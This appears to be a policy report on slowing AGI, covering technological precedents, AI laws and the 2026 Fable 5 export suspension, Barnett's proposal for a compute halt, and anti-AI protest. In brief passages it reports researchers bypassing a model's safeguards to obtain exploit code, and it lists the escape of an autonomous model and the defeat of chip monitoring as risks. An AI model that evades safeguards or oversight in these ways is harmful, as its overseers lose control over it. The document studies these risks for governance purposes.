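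France also had protests, some very large, but the national government was committed to its nuclear program and opponents had few ways to block a plant. So the American slowdown was not inevitable, and it did not stop the technology worldwide. Utilities in the countries that held back burned more coal and gas, and AI Impacts estimates that resistance to nuclear power costs $1 billion to $10 billion and causes 1,000 to 10,000 deaths each year.

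The delay to nuclear power has started to ease now that electricity is scarce again. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy twenty years of power for its data centers from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

A handful of governments froze approvals of genetically modified crops across the European Union. New crops needed EU approval, and approvals stopped after October 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would block further approvals until the EU had rules for labeling the products and tracing them through the food supply. Mad cow disease had recently badly damaged trust in food regulators. Campaigners used this distrust effectively, and supermarkets removed modified ingredients from their own-brand products.

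The freeze ended in May 2004, after about five and a half years, when the EU approved an insect-resistant sweet corn for import. By then the new labeling rules were in force, and the United States, Canada and Argentina had brought a case at the World Trade Organization.

The delay lasted much longer for European farmers. Practically the only genetically modified crop they grow is still an insect-resistant maize approved in 1998, mostly in Spain. The German company BASF waited more than thirteen years for permission to grow a potato with altered starch, which it received in 2010. It gave up on the European market in 2012 and moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina.

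Meanwhile, farmers elsewhere increased their planting of genetically modified crops from less than 2 million hectares in 1996 to about 190 million in 2019. European livestock eat a great deal of modified soy from the Americas. Keeping the crops out of European fields satisfied people who objected to having them grown nearby, but did very little for anyone who thought they endangered the whole world.

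Strict approval also favored large companies. In 2011 the consultancy Phillips McDougall, working for the industry's trade association, put the average cost of bringing a new modified trait to market at $136 million, of which about $35 million went on regulatory tests and registration. A company can recover that by selling maize on several continents, but a university that has made a disease-resistant vegetable usually can't. This was awkward for the many campaigners who disliked modified crops partly because they disliked Monsanto.

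Four companies now sell more than half of the world's commercial seed, but approval costs explain only part of this. Patents favored companies with big portfolios, research was expensive even without approval costs, and the companies bought one another. The seed business also became concentrated in the United States, where approval was easier. This history doesn't justify confidently blaming Europe's rules for the concentration, though they probably made it harder for small companies to enter.

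### Human cloning and edited embryos

In 1997, Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell. Dozens of countries then banned cloning human beings. They never agreed on a binding global treaty, though the United Nations adopted a nonbinding declaration in 2005. Nearly thirty years after Dolly, nobody has produced a verified human clone, although Chinese scientists announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys by a similar method.

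Germline editing means changing an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants can inherit. The tool CRISPR made this cheap enough for many laboratories after 2012, but most scientists in the field agreed that nobody should start a pregnancy with an edited embryo yet. In November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. Other scientists condemned him almost at once, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. In the United States, Congress has forbidden the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) since 2015 to consider applications for trials of germline editing, so no one can get permission for them.

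Grace finds this case notable because countries held back without explicit coordination, even though edited people might make them more competitive. But countries have less reason to edit embryos than that suggests, because any national advantage would take at least twenty years to appear and current methods can cause unintended changes in the child. Couples who want to avoid an inherited disease can often have their embryos tested instead. In 2025 American start-ups announced plans to work on embryo editing, so the restraint may be harder to maintain once the method is safer and someone expects to profit from it.

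### The pause before Asilomar

In July 1974 eleven scientists, led by Paul Berg of Stanford, asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms. They worried that bacteria carrying new genes for toxins, drug resistance or tumor viruses might escape from a laboratory. They had no power to enforce the request, but as far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

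In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, to decide how to end a pause of about seven months on some recombinant DNA experiments. They replaced it with safety precautions that became stricter as the experiments became riskier, and they still ruled out the most dangerous ones. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its funding. It began to relax them a few years later, when the feared accidents had not happened.

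The rules pushed some work abroad. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to clone the human insulin gene flew to Porton Down, a British military research site, to use a laboratory with the required level of containment. Genentech got bacteria to make human insulin first, using synthetic DNA, which the American rules did not cover. Human insulin was on sale by 1982, so the pause and the rules can't have set the industry back far.

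Several conditions helped scientists pause some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974. Only a small number of laboratories could do the work, and many of their leaders knew one another. Most of the laboratories depended on public grants and had no products to lose. The organizers also asked only for a limited pause, which they could end at a meeting already planned. Frontier AI companies are also few, and their leaders know one another, but their investors expect a return.

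### How many cases go unnoticed

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who works on AI governance, thinks people underestimate how often societies hold back from developing a technology. They remember the weapons that arms control failed to prevent, but they rarely hear about weapons nobody built and tend to assume those would never have worked. Maas has collected many cases of such restraint. States started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programs and abandoned most of them. Edward Teller proposed a ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built.

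He is surely right that the record is incomplete, but his cases differ a lot in what they can prove. French hovertrains were abandoned because of conflicts of interest among officials, and nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive as well as dangerous. Weavers did without the flying shuttle for thousands of years because nobody had thought of it. Such cases are evidence against the idea that technology follows a fixed path, but they don't show how to stop something that powerful people want. His list also can't provide a success rate, since nobody has counted all the attempts at restraint that failed.

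Maas does not claim that restraining AGI would be easy or wise, or that it compares well with other approaches. He says several conditions that helped restrain past technologies are weaker or missing for AI. Some abandoned technologies needed long development with no profitable products along the way, and a single institution often controlled the work and could cancel it.

Grace's own list of valuable technologies slowed by concern about safety or ethics is just as uneven. Geoengineering is one of her better examples. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that spraying particles into the upper atmosphere could stop or reverse global warming for $1 billion to $10 billion a year, and that the worldwide benefits would be roughly $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. Most climate scientists oppose research on it, which makes funding hard to get, and environmental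 groups campaign against individual experiments. Governments then hesitate to use it because too little research exists to show that the risks are small. Opponents have stopped this technology early, before any industry depended on it.

Her claim that the FDA banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s is too strong. In 1979, the agency adopted a rule against strep A material in certain vaccines, after some children in an earlier trial developed rheumatic fever. It repealed the rule in 2005, partly because people saw it as an obstacle to research, but a small human trial had already gone ahead by then. The rule probably discouraged much more research than it prohibited.

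Fracking is a poor example of a technology slowed by regulation or protest. France and New York State banned it, but drillers elsewhere in the United States used it to make the country the world's largest producer of oil and gas. Nuclear weapons are an example only if we count their spread rather than their initial development, because the first country to build them did so within a few years.

Grace also cites penicillin as evidence that economic forces are weaker than people think. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mold on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, though about 300,000 Americans a year were dying of bacterial illnesses. Valuable ideas can clearly go unused for years, but this is little help with AI because investors have already noticed it.

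### How AI differs

The cases differ from frontier AI in ways that matter for how long a restriction might hold. The entries below are rough judgments:

| Technology | Military value | Commercial return | How easily outsiders can see the work | Who could do it | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shearing frames | None | Good | Easily | Many mill owners | Decades to spread |
| Nuclear power | Some, through links to weapons | Poor once costs rose | Very easily | Dozens of utilities and a few suppliers | About a decade per plant |
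| Modified crops | None | High for a few major crops | Fairly easily, by testing plants | A few large firms and many laboratories | About a decade per crop |
| Edited embryos | Very little | Small so far | With difficulty | Many clinics and laboratories | A generation to see full results |
| Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Possible | Still distant | With difficulty | A small number of laboratories | Months per experiment |
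| Frontier AI | High | Potentially enormous | Data centers easily, research with difficulty | A few companies, with others close behind | Months per model |

Governments find it harder to hold back a technology with military value because they must worry about what rivals are doing in secret. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then greatly expanded its program. Some states have given up nuclear weapons programs, but many of them had an ally's protection, and inspectors could look for the large facilities needed to make nuclear material. An agreement on AI would need something comparable.

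AI is also harder to restrain because AI companies already have paying customers, whereas no large industry would lose income if germline editing and geoengineering stayed banned. Nuclear power is a more encouraging precedent for people who want delay, since utilities gave up on it even after investing heavily. But they did so largely because the plants had stopped looking profitable, and a regulator would have to make frontier training a very bad investment to get the same result.

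AI is easier to regulate in two respects. A large data center is about as hard to hide as a power station, and only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models. But better algorithms could let developers avoid the rules, as Genentech did in 1978 by using a different method in its insulin work.

The biggest problem may be that AI develops faster than these earlier technologies did. The European freeze on crop approvals lasted the roughly five years it took to write and pass new labeling rules. A seed company might have brought out one new generation of products in that time, while AI developers release several generations of models. But if AGI is close, a seven-month pause like the one in 1974 could matter much more than it did to biologists.

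Nuclear power is the closest overall precedent for AI. Like AI, it needs huge investments in visible places, depends on permits, and can unite neighbors who object to local nuisances with people who fear a catastrophe. Modified crops better show what happens when one region acts alone, and Asilomar shows what a few leading researchers can do if they agree. None of these technologies was as attractive to both armies and investors as AI is now. American nuclear regulation also took most of a decade to make new plants uneconomical, so anyone who hopes to slow AGI the same way has to assume it is at least that far off.

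## Laws that bind AI developers

American regulation slowed nuclear power largely by making reactors too expensive to build. No AI law has had a similar effect on frontier training. The laws in force in Europe and the United States mostly require developers to assess risks, publish safety plans and report accidents, and a company can do all of this while it trains its next model. Stronger measures are mostly still proposals. When the US government held up two frontier models in June 2026, it used an export order for one and an informal request for the other.

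| Measure | How it could delay a model | Examples | Known delay to a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Fixed cost of staff and paperwork | EU AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act | None |
| Outside audit | Fixed cost, plus waiting if release depends on the result | FRONTIER Act (proposed) | None |
| Liability | Expected damages make a hasty release less profitable | Ordinary injury law, SB 1047 (vetoed) | None |
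| Approval before release | Waiting time | US export order of June 2026 | Weeks, for customers |
| Cap on training compute | Hard stop above a certain size | Proposals only | None |
| Prohibition | Hard stop | Proposals only | None |

### Safety plans and incident reports

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main requirements apply to developers that use more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, issue a report on each new frontier model by the time they deploy it, and tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Developers don't need permission to train or release a model, and their staff can write the report while still testing the model.

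Such a law can delay a model only through its fixed cost, which is the money and staff time that compliance takes regardless of the model's size. If compliance took fifty employees at $500,000 each per year, it would cost $25 million a year, or about 0.03 percent of the $81 billion Anthropic raised in November.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it has had little chance to delay anything. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's.

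The EU AI Act goes further than either. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer then has to notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue. It can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. But the act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it gives officials little basis for stopping a training run.

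No public evidence shows that any of these laws delayed the training or release of a frontier model. European users have waited for AI products, but usually because of data protection law. In 2023 Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU about two months later than in most of the world, and it kept developing its models in the meantime. SB 53 came into force during the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic. The law may have delayed the company by a few days without anyone noticing, but a large delay is hard to believe.

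### Audits and promises

Having an outside auditor check whether a developer follows its own safety plan delays a model only if the developer has to wait for the result. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft bill that would have made the largest developers hire licensed auditors every six months. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation per day. A company could therefore have paid up to $30 million for a single violation that lasted 30 days, possibly less than a month's head start is worth. Because the audits would have followed a fixed schedule, a developer could also have released a model between two of them.

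Obernolte and Trahan introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23 with two more members from each party. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists a referral to committee but no vote. Under the bill, licensed "independent verification organizations" would continually assess whether the biggest developers' plans were good enough, according to BillTrack50's summary.

Under the 2025 version of SB 813, a California bill, private organizations approved by the state would certify AI developers, who could then use the certificate as a defense if someone sued over harm their models had caused. This gives companies a reason to accept an audit, but it also lowers the damages they can expect to pay, so a developer that would have held back a risky model for fear of lawsuits might release it sooner.

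Companies have also promised audits without a law requiring them. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord goes further than SB 53 on outside auditing, since SB 53 doesn't require an auditor. However, California can fine a company that breaks its published safety plan, while nobody can fine a company for breaking the accord. The accord's main commitments also don't require signatories to wait before training or releasing a model.

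### Lawsuits

Liability influences developers through expected damages, which are the probability of a harmful accident multiplied by what the developer would have to pay. Suppose a new model would earn $200 million a month and has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 billion in damage, so the expected damages are $100 million. If two more months of testing would halve the risk, waiting would reduce expected damages by $50 million but lose $400 million in earnings, so the developer releases the model now. Waiting would be profitable only if the chance of the accident were above 8 percent.

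Liability gives developers the weakest incentive to prevent the worst accidents. A company cannot pay out more than it is worth, and nobody would collect damages after human extinction. Courts may also struggle to decide whether a model caused a particular harm. Liability could still slow a developer indirectly if insurers refused to cover models that had not passed certain tests, but it is a poor tool for someone whose main fear is loss of control.

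California's SB 1047 would have let the state act before a disaster. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Before training began, a developer would have needed a safety protocol and a way to shut the model down. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state could have sought up to 10 percent of the cost of the training compute for a first violation that caused harm, and up to 30 percent for later ones. If the compute cost $1 billion, the maximum penalties would have been $100 million and $300 million.

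Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that a model's size and cost were a bad guide to its danger, since smaller specialized models might be just as harmful. SB 53, also by Senator Scott Wiener, became law a year later without the shutdown requirement or the ban on unreasonably risky releases. Of these state laws and bills, SB 1047 would have regulated training most directly, though a company with a finished safety protocol could still have started a training run on schedule.

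### Approval before release

A rule that requires approval makes developers wait. If officials need 30 days to examine a model, and the developer would have spent 20 of those days on its own tests, the model comes out 10 days late. These delays do not add up from one model to the next, because developers can train the next one while they wait.

A wait before internal use, like the 60 to 90 days Amodei proposed, could delay four successive models by a total of eight to twelve months if each depended completely on help from the one before. The actual delay would be shorter because researchers and older models would keep working during each wait.

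China already requires a form of approval for public chatbots. Since August 2023, companies have generally had to pass a security assessment and register before offering one to the Chinese public. Baidu presented its Ernie Bot in March 2023 and opened it to everyone at the end of August, once it had approval. The rules apply to public services, so Baidu could keep training models while it waited.

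The Trump administration considered something similar after Anthropic previewed its Mythos model, which was unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reports that in May 2026 officials were weighing whether to require government clearance for some frontier models. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, compared the system to the FDA's review of drugs.

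The order Trump signed on June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), was much milder. Under it, developers can voluntarily give the government access to models with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

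### The Fable 5 suspension

Ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, his administration forced a frontier model off the market. Anthropic had released Fable 5 publicly on June 9. The same day, it gave a few trusted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that an export control directive arrived on June 12. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model in the United States or abroad.

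The government ordered a suspension only for foreign nationals. Anthropic shut both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A US official also confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued the directive, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The law firm calls it the first known case in which the United States used export controls against a particular frontier model.

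The reasons for the order are less clear. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested the same tasks on weaker models and says they could find the same flaws. It also complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had an interest in downplaying the problem, and officials may have known more than they told the company.

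Commerce allowed some American organizations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. According to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick seen by Reuters, Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on protocols for future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions.

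Customers lost access to Fable 5 for a little under three weeks. The order came too late to delay the model's training, but it might have slowed work on its successor by taking Anthropic's best models away from foreign researchers. Anthropic relies on its own models for research, so losing a strong one even for a few weeks could plausibly matter. Neither of Anthropic's announcements mentions such a delay.

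On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). Officials approved access customer by customer, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web (2026). OpenAI agreed to this temporarily but objected to making it the normal procedure. The request may have felt close to an order, because OpenAI had just seen what the government could do to Anthropic.

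These are the best-documented cases of an American government holding back a frontier model, and both happened without a new statute. They show how fast officials can act once alarmed. Anthropic wants officials to block models only through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. Such a process would be harder to abuse and probably slower.

### Caps and bans on training

Current laws allow developers to exceed their compute thresholds. In Europe, a developer that crosses 10^25 operations takes on extra duties. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a worldwide cap on compute and list ways to enforce it. Chips could be designed not to exceed a set amount of computation, or to stop working without a renewed license. Governments could keep a registry of chips, check the identity of buyers and limit production. Al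 Ramiah and colleagues concede that some of these mechanisms, especially changes to hardware, are not ready.

Proposals reportedly often include a ceiling of 10^25 operations per training run and a limit of 10^20 operations per second for a cluster. A cluster running at that limit would reach the ceiling in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. Enforcing the ceiling would therefore require checking how long each training run lasted as well as limiting the size of clusters.

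Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest keeping up with better algorithms by lowering the ceiling whenever a model matches the previous best performance with less compute. Regulators would need the power to do this quickly. The EU has a partial precedent, since the Commission can change the AI Act's threshold without a new law.

Congress has not come close to passing a cap. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a pause on building large AI data centers until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation, but as of July Brookings saw relatively little support for the bill. The pause would cut off new compute without stopping training on existing chips.

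The FRONTIER Act contains a narrower power that would apply directly to training. If a frontier model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the commerce secretary could order its developer to suspend development as well as deployment. Officials could use this power only if they learned of the danger in time and could show that it was imminent, and the people most worried about AGI don't expect either to happen reliably.

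### The fight over state laws

Since 2025, opponents of state AI laws have tried to get them preempted, meaning overridden by a federal rule. Senator Ted Cruz put a provision in that year's budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing AI laws for ten years and withheld federal money from those that did. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Another Republican, Marsha Blackburn, proposed the amendment removing it (Butler, 2025, *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*), and even Cruz eventually voted for it.

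Republican leaders tried to attach preemption to another unrelated bill and failed again. By March 2026 they hoped to pass it with a package on children's online safety, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*.

Trump also tried to act without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and he threatened some of their broadband funding. Colorado rewrote its AI law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on suits by xAI and the Justice Department. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal rules already override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) covers critics' objection that neither the president nor the commission has the authority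 to preempt state law.

How these proposals would affect attempts to delay AGI depends on which powers they leave to the states. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development. It did not want Congress to interfere with local decisions about where to put data centers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). Under that plan a town could refuse a data center, but California could not pass another bill like SB 1047. The draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have imposed a three-year freeze on state laws about how developers build AI, while leaving states free to regulate how people use it.

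The FRONTIER Act is narrower. As introduced, it would stop states from adding duties for developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. On November 19 Trahan proposed changing the bill to "floor preemption", in which federal rules would replace weaker state laws and leave stronger ones in place. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not accepted the changes. Her version would also require disclosure and audits when a company uses AI to build new AI models with little human involvement.

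Supporters of a single standard reasonably complain that complying with many different laws is costly. At a panel on December 1, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, said that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Keith (2026) reports the exchange in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* and notes that the country still has no comprehensive federal law.

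The United States may not get a federal law that binds AI developers soon. The Democrats' majorities, at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, fall short of the two-thirds they would need to override a veto by Trump. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, expects the federal debate to stall and more bills to come from the states.

Preempting state AI laws would remove little delay today, because no state law is known to be delaying frontier models. It would matter more if a state were about to pass a stronger law. States could still pass one if Congress set only a minimum standard, but a freeze on state laws would prevent that during years in which some developers hope to build AGI.

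### Whether rules on products speed up research

Some people who would welcome a moratorium on frontier training fear that ordinary AI regulation will deprive society of useful products while dangerous models arrive just as soon or a little sooner. In their view, if states forbid AI in certain jobs or old laws keep people from using it, companies will earn less from applications and put more of their chips and engineers into research.

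A law that bans some AI products could speed up AI research for a while by freeing chips. Suppose a developer uses 60 of every 100 chips to serve customers and 40 for research and training. A new rule makes some products illegal, which frees 6 of the 60. If all 6 go to research and training, the compute for that work rises by 15 percent. With effective compute growing ninefold a year, as in the earlier illustration, this would bring later capabilities forward by about three weeks.

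The effect weakens if the rule also reduces what the company can spend, because developers fund research from sales and from investors who expect sales. In the same example, the gain disappears once the rule leaves the developer with about 13 percent fewer chips than it would otherwise have had. A rule that affects a few products probably won't reduce investment that much, but one that closes off a large part of the market might, and it would then slow research.

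The freed chips may not go to research. When compute is scarce, other customers are waiting for it, and a developer that can't sell a hiring tool can sell more programming help. The Fable 5 suspension was a small natural experiment because Anthropic suddenly stopped serving its newest model, but the company has not said in its announcements what it did with the spare chips. Many customers could have switched to Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model that stayed available.

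The objection is therefore plausible for narrow rules over a short period, but doubtful for broad rules over several years. It barely applies to SB 53 or the EU's duties for the largest models, because those laws regulate the developers of frontier models rather than a particular use of AI. It is, however, a reason to object to the division of powers in the June draft. If states could regulate only the use of AI, they could pass only the laws that are least likely to slow AGI and might slightly speed it up.

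### Whether governments can wait

Peter Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window*, published in August, that governments may lose the ability to impose strong laws on AI by the time the danger becomes obvious. If they kept that ability, weak laws today might not matter much. He examines what could make a halt infeasible even if the major governments all wanted one. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long advocated stopping the development of superhuman AI.

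The halt he has in mind works like this:

1. Governments prohibit training runs above a compute threshold.
2. They move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centers and track new chips from the factory.
3. They restrict research that would let people train dangerous models with less compute or on scattered machines.
4. Rival countries inspect one another to make sure that everyone complies.

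People could keep using existing models that were not catastrophically dangerous. Barnett focuses on training because it is much easier to control than use. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but the finished model can run on a cluster of only a few. The largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, so a thief could carry one on a portable drive. A developer that deleted a dangerous model might be unable to prove to a rival country that no copy was left.

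He identifies fifteen ways in which governments could lose the option of a halt, and judges how hard each would be to undo:

| How hard to reverse | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms; new methods that need far less training compute; a dangerous model is trained; a dangerous model is released; an autonomous model escapes human control |
| Difficult | Existing chips spread beyond tracking; chip production spreads; training works on scattered machines; limits on research fail; society comes to depend on AI; power shifts among countries |
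| Reversible | Developers defeat the monitoring of chips; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse inspections; states cannot deter violations |

Several of these problems make others worse. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model, so inspectors have to find smaller and smaller clusters. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A training run that takes 100,000 chips today would therefore take 100 in a little over six years at the low end of that range, or in about twenty months at the high end. Inspectors could easily miss a cluster of 100 chips, even if they found every cluster of 100,000.

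Models that can do AI research would make secret programs harder to detect. A government can interview the fairly small number of people able to advance the frontier, and it might notice if they disappeared into a secret program, but it could not monitor copies of a model this way. A company might also see a research model as less dangerous than one that could design a weapon, and so be more willing to build it.

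Barnett recommends steps that stop well short of a halt. Governments would count existing chips, require new ones to report their location, and keep advanced chip factories in a few cooperative countries. They would encourage small customers to rent chips in large data centers instead of buying their own. They would pay for research on monitoring, make developers report their capabilities, and start exchanging information with China. He points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deeply distrusting each other.

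Barnett's list of mechanisms is more convincing than his suggestion that it will soon be too late to act. He gives no date, and he admits that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or how to recognize a point of no return. That uncertainty supports acting early if the measures do little harm. They may do more harm than he suggests, because tracking chips and favoring large data centers would give governments and the biggest cloud companies more control over who can use AI. Barnett also defines "catastrophically dangerous" very broadly, to include a model that someone could modify to help build a dangerous one. Under that definition, the threshold for a halt might have to be low from the start.

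Barnett expects people to grow more dependent on AI and companies to grow more powerful, both of which would make a halt harder to pass. But in 2026 voters have become more willing to restrict AI even as they use it more.

Existing laws provide only a small part of what he asks for. Under SB 53 and the EU AI Act, officials receive some reports on risks and incidents, and SB 53 also protects employees who warn about catastrophic dangers. Neither law requires chips to report their location. Under Trahan's revised bill, the government would at least learn when a company had begun to hand AI research over to its models. Barnett thinks this development would do more than any other to make limits on research unworkable.

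## Protest and campaigns against data centers

Some protesters want companies to stop building more capable AI, and many more want to keep data centers out of their towns. The first group's demand would delay AGI directly, but so far they have had to rely on persuasion. Local groups have more power because town councils and county boards control many of the permits data centers need. But most of the projects local groups stop probably have little to do with frontier training.

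### Groups that want AI paused or banned

PauseAI, founded in the Netherlands in 2023, campaigns for an international treaty that would halt the training of more capable models until developers can build them safely. Its supporters hold peaceful demonstrations and write to politicians. StopAI, a smaller group in the San Francisco Bay Area, wants a permanent ban on AGI. Police have arrested some of its members for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, mostly lobbies legislators. By December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians had signed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems, though signing doesn't commit them to vote for any particular bill.

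Protests against AI itself have been small. About 200 people joined the "Stop the AI Race" march in San Francisco on March 21, 2026, the largest AI safety protest in American history according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*. Earlier protests had drawn closer to 25. A month before the march, more than 300 people packed into the city hall in New Brunswick, New Jersey, to oppose a single 27,000-square-foot data center (Jefferson Public Radio, *Inside the Box*, 2026), and the council canceled the project that evening.

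Michaël Trazzi, the head organizer of the San Francisco march, told Understanding AI that he wanted a demand Anthropic's leaders and employees could support, rather than the largest possible crowd. He therefore asked for a conditional pause, in which a company promises to stop if all the others do. In September 2025, he and Denys Sheremet had already gone on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office for two and a half weeks, asking Google to promise to stop releasing models if everyone else agreed to do the same. They ended the strike for health reasons. Four months later, a journalist asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause that every other company had joined, and he answered, "I think so."

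A conditional pause avoids the objection that a company that stops would only give its lead to a rival. It is also very easy to promise, because every company can agree and then continue as long as one competitor refuses. Trazzi's campaign did not specify what would count as stopping or who would check. This helped bring people with different views to the march, but companies would have to settle those details before any of them stopped.

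By the autumn of 2026 the heads of several leading companies were calling for a slowdown, and Anthropic had postponed its next pretraining run. Protesters had asked for a slowdown first, but it is hard to tell whether they had any influence, since the companies were also becoming alarmed by what their own models could do.

### Whether stigma could slow AGI without a law

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, argued in 2023 that moral disgust could slow AGI more than even very strict regulation. He did not say whether this would be good, only that most forecasts ignored it. His argument goes roughly like this:

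1. AI outrages people by taking their jobs, by producing things like sex robots that look like children, or by helping someone commit a massacre.
2. People come to see building AI as evil, and they look down on anyone connected with it.
3. Researchers leave for other well-paid technical work because they can't bear the shame. Miller imagined parents disowning them and landlords refusing to rent to them.
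4. Investors sell their shares to avoid being tainted, and the falling price drives out others who have no moral objection.
5. Suppliers of chips, cloud computing, banking and legal services stop dealing with AI companies.
6. Governments find it easier to agree on a ban, and ordinary people report anyone who breaks it.

Many Americans already dislike AI. In an NBC survey cited by Understanding AI, 46 percent had a negative impression of it and 26 percent a positive one. But Miller's argument depends on them despising the people who build it, which is a much stronger reaction. Someone who thinks chatbots are bad for teenagers may still be proud of a daughter who works at Google.

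There is little sign of researchers leaving out of shame. Some have quit over safety, but often to build AI at another company, as Anthropic's founders did. Trazzi says support from Google employees was crucial to his hunger strike, so some people inside the companies are at least receptive. Stigma would probably drive out the most conscientious employees first, much as Scott Alexander feared that shaming would slow only the companies that could be shamed. Companies can also replace some of the lost labor with AI, which they were much less able to do when Miller wrote.

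Investors have become a little more cautious. CNA's *Investors cooled on data center stocks in third quarter, filings show* (2026) reports a Reuters analysis of nearly 6,400 filings by pension funds, hedge funds and other institutions. At least 138 funds sold all their data center stocks in the third quarter of 2026, while 119 bought them for the first time. The number of holders fell by less than 1 percent, and the number of funds that held AI stocks rose slightly. Funds don't have to explain their trades in these filings, but Reuters attributes the cooling to fear that the midterm elections would lead to limits on construction, which is a worry about profits rather than a moral objection.

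According to Dagens PS's *Motståndet mot datacenter växer*, American banks now look closely at local support and permits before they finance a data center, because they don't want to spend months on a project that a county then rejects. Local opposition can therefore make capital harder to get, even if the banks themselves don't object to AI. However, this mainly affects developers that need to borrow for a particular site, since a company with plenty of cash can build without a loan.

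The argument is weakest for suppliers, because a chipmaker that earns most of its money from AI would lose far more by turning down an AI company than a caterer would. Understanding AI cites a Wired report that factories making servers and electrical equipment for data centers face almost no opposition, even though a protest at one could affect many data centers at once.

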